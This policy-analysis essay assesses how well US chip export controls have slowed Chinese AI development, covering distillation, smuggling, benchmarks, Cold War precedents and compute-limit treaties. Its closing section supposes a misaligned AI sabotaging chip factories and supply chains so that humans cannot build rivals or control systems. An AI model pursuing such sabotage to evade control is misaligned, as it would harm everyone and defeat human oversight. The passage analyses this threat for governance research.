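The best-known explanation is that Chinese developers train their models more efficiently, and DeepSeek is the usual example. By its own account, DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Renting those chips would have cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A month later it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculates that o1, a similar OpenAI model, took ten times as many.

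DeepSeek's engineers found ways to reduce the computing resources their models need. One method compresses what a model stores about the text it has already processed, so it needs less memory. Another simplifies reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, by removing the second model normally used to evaluate its progress.

But DeepSeek published these methods, so American developers could use them too. Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute find new methods faster than those with a lot. Testing ideas takes compute, and American companies can pay more for researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Scarcity may push a company towards riskier ideas that save compute, but efficient training alone probably explains little of why the gap is small.

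DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not think efficiency had solved the problem of limited compute. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. This is better evidence than most Chinese executives' comments on the controls, because he was admitting a weakness rather than advertising a product. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips suggests that domestic hardware had not solved the problem a year later.

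### Learning from American models

A follower can save much more compute by learning from the leader, even if all it learns is that an approach works. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute, although OpenAI had revealed little about its method.

A developer can also train its model on a rival model's answers to millions of questions, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) cite Anthropic's figure of more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax alone. Epoch AI thinks those exchanges could have provided 100 billion tokens of text, while about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to another model.

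Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but by less than tenfold. A reduction of about that size is needed to explain a lag of three to eight months. The leader cannot get the same reduction because it has no stronger model to copy.

Distillation works less well when the copy is much smaller than the original. On one mathematics test, R1 solved 80 percent of the problems, a copy that used nearly as many parameters for each token solved 73 percent, and a copy that used about a twenty-fifth as many as R1 solved 29 percent. A developer that relies on distillation must also wait for the leader's next release before training on it, so it can follow closely but not overtake. The record since 2023 fits this pattern. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes cycles in which open models close in on one generation of closed models just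 as the next arrives.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did badly at hacking. American developers try to stop their public models from writing exploits, which would leave few good examples to copy. In 41 exploit tasks, K3 never took full control of its target, while the best American models did so in about 20 of them.

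American companies can make their models harder to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic have been shutting Moonshot out, and it has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta instead, according to a Reuters report cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot's effort to find other models suggests that it finds their answers useful.

### Nvidia chips from abroad

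Smuggled and rented chips explain part of the puzzle. They made up more than half of the compute available to Chinese firms at the end of 2025, and they were mostly better than what those firms could buy at home. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for the development of Kimi K3. The best Chinese model of the summer therefore depended partly on a gap in the export controls that Washington closed in November.

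DeepSeek's case is less clear. It trained V3 on H800s, which had once been legal to buy. In February 2026, two months before V4 came out, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally have bought in China. The official offered no public proof. CAISI ran V4 on H200s and B200s in its own tests, and DeepSeek has placed a large order for Huawei's 950DTs to run models, but neither fact shows which chips DeepSeek used to train V4.

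Foreign chips can't fully explain the puzzle, because estimates that include them still give the United States about six times as much compute. But because of those chips, K3 is poor evidence of what Chinese developers could achieve under effective controls.

### Tests that flatter followers

Some of the apparent closeness between Chinese and American models comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on those CAISI had fixed in advance.

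| Test | Public questions? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 46% | 79% |
| Translating programs (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |

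A developer can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, but can't tune it for questions it has never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the size of the gap, since the hacking challenges are public and show the widest gap in the table. The mathematics problems show no gap because both models solve nearly all of them, which leaves a better model no room to score higher.

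Counting in months can also make a large difference in ability look small. When American models improve quickly, a model eight months behind is much worse. CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

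Cybersecurity tests, by contrast, can understate a model's ability. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). A low score on such a test would partly reflect Moonshot's caution.

Better tests therefore move the estimated lag from three months towards eight. That is closer to the 14 months that the compute gap would suggest, but still well short.

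### Where the shortage shows

Training one good model takes a small share of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs that produced released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12.3 percent of Zhipu's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

A large training run would use only a small share of China's total compute. Fifty thousand H100s, less than 2 percent of the compute available to Chinese firms, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about one month with 8-bit arithmetic or two months with 16-bit. Even when a company has enough compute for such a run, a shortage can still limit how many ideas it tests and how many customers it serves.

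The evidence of a compute shortage is clearest in how Chinese AI companies serve customers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Zhipu had already rationed sign-ups for its coding product. When DeepSeek launched V4, it said that a lack of high-end compute limited how much of the Pro version it could offer, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's new systems arrived in volume.

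Prices are weaker evidence of a chip shortage. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol and nearly three times DeepSeek's launch price for V4 Pro. A company short of chips would charge more, but K3.1 Pro may also be expensive to run.

Releasing a model's weights is one way around a shortage of computing capacity. Krywko points out that other organisations can then host K3 on their own machines, so far more people can use it than Moonshot could serve. Moonshot gives up some revenue from customers who go elsewhere, but it would have had to turn many of them away.

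The effect on experiments is harder to see from outside. In principle a follower needs fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leader what works. MiniMax's high share for final training fits that idea, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 percent without its video models. Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, said in early 2026 that the gap with American AI might be widening.

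Reports from November also point to slower development. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but had moved its target to the end of the year, and the new American restrictions could delay it into 2027. If Moonshot lost all its compute abroad, the time between its top models could grow from six months to twelve or more. KIberblick notes that both accounts come from unnamed insiders, and companies that want the rules relaxed have reason to describe them as harmful.

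### What the model gap reveals about denial

Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with free access to chips, so the small gap in models does not show that the controls failed. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up or taken the lead. The steady lag of about seven months does not show that the controls worked either, since followers in many industries stay a little behind while they copy the leader. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to a steady gap in compute.

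If Washington wants to keep a dangerous ability out of Chinese hands, the record so far suggests that chip controls delay China by months rather than deny it the ability altogether. In an Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can now download a model with that ability. A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it to repair their software.

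Relative denial looks more successful when the measure is how much work each side can do with its models, rather than how good its best model is. A country with a sixth of the compute can run roughly a sixth as many copies of an equally demanding model. That limits how many customers its companies can serve and how many AI agents they can run. It could eventually affect the quality of its models too. Epoch AI expects AI systems to speed up AI research much more in the next few years, and the companies with the most compute can run the most of these systems.

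Kimi K4 will be an early test of how much compute abroad mattered. K3 came out in July 2026, so at Moonshot's usual pace K4 would follow around January 2027. If it arrives then and comes close to the best American models, compute abroad mattered less than the insiders say. A delay until mid-2027 would fit their account. But Moonshot has been losing access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at about the same time as it lost access to chips, so a late K4 would not show which loss had hurt it more.

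## What the record can say about other attempts to deny compute

Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. One way to judge how well relative denial has worked is to convert that gap into time. If Nvidia's output grew throughout at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI finds for new compute worldwide, it was at Huawei's present level

ln 25 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 3.5 years

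ago. The real lag is probably nearer three years, because world output grew about sixfold in 2023. By this measure, Huawei's output in 2026 is roughly where Nvidia's was in the middle of 2023.

Tighter controls lengthen China's lag less than one might expect. Doubling the gap in output adds only about nine months, because the leader's output doubles in that time. If Huawei had only Chinese memory and fell 100-fold behind in 2028, as Epoch AI expects, the lag would be five years.

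China's lag is also shorter in the compute it can use than in the chips it makes. Epoch AI finds that the world's total stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the sixfold American lead that Rhodium Group estimates equals about 18 months of growth, and the twelvefold lead it expects under strict enforcement would equal 25 months.

Absolute denial looks much worse. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 H100e, and an H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of full speed, repeating that run would take

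2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (880,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 29,000 seconds

or about eight hours. With 16-bit arithmetic it would take 16 hours.

Nobody could train a model this way, because Huawei's chips go to many customers, half of the chips have slow memory, and a single run could not use so many efficiently. A more realistic measure is the number of chips needed to repeat the run in the time the original took, which was 90 to 100 days according to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. About 6,500 H100s could do it in 90 days with 16-bit arithmetic. That is less than 1 percent of Huawei's 2026 output and about 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. To keep China below this level, the United States would have had to stop more than 99 percent of each, and nearly all rentals and legal sales too.

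Better training methods make a fixed level of ability even harder to deny. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, three years of progress would cut the number of H100s needed from 6,500 to about 240.

A limit well above today's largest training runs would be easier to enforce. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Huawei's 2026 chip output could in principle repeat that run in 17 days. The same chips would need 18 years for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, a size that some forecasters think possible by 2030.

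### The controls on the Soviet bloc

The closest precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it from 1949 to 1994 to keep computers, machine tools and other technology from the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, find that CoCom plausibly helped the West stay ahead but that its effect is hard to separate from that of the weak Soviet economy. They cite the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it delayed progress. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

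The leaks were large. The Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, had about a thousand agents collecting foreign technology by the early 1980s. The Pentagon used a Soviet defector's documents to calculate that this effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years within a decade. The Pentagon wanted stricter controls, so it had a reason to stress the losses.

Companies in allied countries also sold the Soviets restricted equipment. Toshiba's machine-tool company sold them machines for making quieter submarine propellers after it learned that French firms were selling them similar ones. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* judges that CoCom worked, even though the United States was the only one of its 17 members to control re-exports.

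Much of the technology the Soviets obtained did them little good. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee competing for the same IBM computer. Lind and Mastanduno add that factory managers avoided new technology because installing it could make them miss their production quotas. China has wasted chips in poorly planned data centres, but its companies compete for customers, sell abroad and have hired engineers from ASML and TSMC. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Lind and Mastanduno therefore expect controls to be harder to sustain against China.

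Quantity may matter more in AI than it did in the Cold War cases. A few milling machines could improve a whole class of Soviet submarines, while a company that wants to stay at the AI frontier needs tens of thousands of new chips every year or two. That makes relative denial (keeping a rival behind) easier than it was under CoCom. The Soviet experience is more relevant to absolute denial (keeping a rival from having a dangerous capability at all), since a few thousand chips can be enough for such a capability. The Soviet Union stayed behind in microelectronics and still threatened NATO for four decades.

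### What is particular to this case

The United States has had to use peacetime trade law. BIS can refuse a licence, and prosecutors can charge a smuggler, but neither can recover chips that have reached China. Companies also had time to stockpile before some of the rules took effect.

The companies bound by the rules earned money from the sales they were supposed to refuse, so Nvidia kept designing chips to fit just inside the limits. The US government's commitment also changed. It banned the H20 and within a year was ready to license the much better H200.

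A government with more legal power, fewer commercial interests and a steadier policy could probably have denied China more compute. But most governments that restrict their own exporters in peacetime will face some of these problems, as CoCom's members did. In the 1970s, CoCom's members granted themselves thousands of exceptions a year.

China is also an unusually difficult target. Few other countries could spend $150 billion on a chip industry, staff it with their own engineers and threaten the supply of a material the other side needs. A smaller country would depend almost entirely on smuggled and rented chips, so the same controls would probably leave it much further behind.

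Throughout this period, the rest of the world kept making more and better chips. The rapid growth in Nvidia's output helped relative denial, but the larger supply made absolute denial harder because there were always chips to smuggle, rent or buy through a front company.

### If China helped enforce a limit

Some researchers want governments to agree to limit the compute anyone may use to train a model, because they fear that more advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Several of their proposals build on the export controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the best chips. It points out that controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one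 to three. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) would add production caps and a chip registry.

China's help would stop many of the leaks. Under an agreement, Chinese police could shut down the brokers who now sell restricted chips openly, customs officers could seize shipments, and inspectors could visit SMIC's factories. The smuggling totals are therefore a poor guide to how much would leak if Beijing wanted the limit to hold. The main danger would be a government secretly breaking the agreement, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, plan for cheating by well-funded states.

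New production is easier to control than chips already sold, and this finding applies best to other attempts to deny compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could track every new AI chip, or halt production altogether, because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the EUV machines. Barnett agrees that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding old ones. The American experience supports this view, since ASML's EUV machines never reached SMIC, while hundreds of thousands of accelerators got past the controls. But TSMC made millions of dies for Huawei without identifying the real customer, so having few factories helps only if someone checks their orders.

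Existing chips are a much bigger problem for an agreement than for export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a firm limit on the size of a training run. These four are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by Scher and colleagues, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table shows how many H100s could reach each limit in 90 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of full speed. The last column compares that number with the 4.0 million H100e that Chinese firms will have at the end of 2026, according to the cautious estimate.

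| Limit or training run | Operations | H100s for 90 days | Share of China's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues' limit | 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.01% |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit | 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,500 | 0.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 4% |
| Miotti and colleagues' and Aguirre's limit | 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 8% |

Inspectors could probably find a site large enough to break the highest limit, but sites that break only the lower limits would be harder to find. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.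 Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if its owner is actively hiding it. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in about two months.

Scher and colleagues would therefore ban any group of more than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers, outside monitored sites. A few dozen smuggled chips at a Chinese university do little to weaken the export controls, but they would violate this agreement. Smuggled chips would also be the hardest to find, because they have the fewest accurate records.

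*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building a security processor into each new accelerator to enforce the rules. Rival governments would have to trust it. Beijing has already accused Nvidia of security flaws in the H20, so it is unlikely to accept an American design. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if they disagree. They also suggest testing a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices.

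Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. They could take 18 months to four years to build and another four years to spread widely. If the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before the mechanisms arrived would make up only about 3 percent of the total after four years. But they would still amount to tens of millions of H100 equivalents, far more than a violator needs. A plan that relies on new hardware must also find the old chips or wait for them to wear out.

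The growth of China's chip industry makes an agreement harder in some ways. Barnett wants governments to keep production concentrated by controlling chipmaking tools. If those controls also lead China to build its own tools and factories, as they may have begun to do, inspectors will have more sites to watch, and China could resume production on its own if it left the agreement. The main incentive Belfield proposes for joining, access to the best chips, would also be weaker. Beijing blocked many of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell, so it might not give up much for such access, though a country with no chip industry might.

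Restraint by the United States alone could not easily replace an agreement. If American developers stopped adding compute and Chinese developers' compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a sixfold US lead in compute would disappear in two years. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the United States might not need an agreement in the short term if strong chip controls and cybersecurity preserved its lead. But Chinese models are only three to eight months behind, so the United States would have little time.

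On balance, China's cooperation would make new chips much easier to control than they have been since 2022. But the old chips would remain, and each would matter more under the stricter limits. Barnett therefore argues that governments should start tracking chips before they decide whether to limit them. That seems right, because a register begun after years of smuggling would start with large gaps.

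### If an attacker did not need to spare the supply chain

An attacker might instead want to deny compute to everyone else. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might do this to stop people from building a rival or a system to control it. It could use force or sabotage, which, unlike export controls, would not require licences, allied governments or companies willing to lose sales.

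Most of the leakage since 2022 depended on factories outside China that kept producing, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker stopped those factories. There would soon be nothing new to smuggle. The concentration of the supply chain, which helps inspectors, would also help the attacker, since the loss of one critical supplier could halt production of the best chips worldwide. Cutting off new supply could therefore be much easier than the American experience suggests.

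Recovery from an attack would be slow. China's long and still unfinished effort to build an EUV machine is some of the best available evidence on how long rebuilding might take, but it may overstate the time. Governments would treat the work as an emergency, and the surviving engineers at ASML and its suppliers would already know how to build the machines.

Denying compute completely would still be difficult, because destroying factories leaves existing chips in place. By the end of 2026 the world will have about 47 million H100e. The 6,500 H100s that could repeat GPT-4's training run are about one seven-thousandth of that total. Epoch AI finds that five American companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025. If they still held that share at the end of 2026 and the attacker destroyed all of their chips, almost 14 million H100e would remain, spread among many owners.

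An attacker could still stop frontier training for a time, because very large runs need very large data centres, which are few and easy to find. But survivors could link chips at separate sites, and Barnett notes that developers keep publishing better ways to train models over slow connections. People could also keep using the models they already had. The largest open models have weights of about a terabyte and can run on a small cluster of GPUs.

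Barnett describes a RAND report on how governments might stop an AI that had spread across many computers. Its extreme options include disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, or trying to shut down the internet. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough, partly because some data centres have shielding. A hostile AI trying to deny compute to everyone else would have the same difficulty reaching all their chips, and people would be trying to stop it.

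The length of the denial would matter more than it has for China, because chips fail and nobody could replace them without new production. An attacker that kept the factories closed for many years might eventually get close to absolute denial. The export controls haven't tested this, because China's stock of compute has grown every year.

An AI would also need working chips, so unless it had a protected stock or could make its own, it would have a reason to leave some factories running. It would then have to keep their chips away from people who had good reason to steal them, and the evidence on smuggling and front companies would become relevant again.
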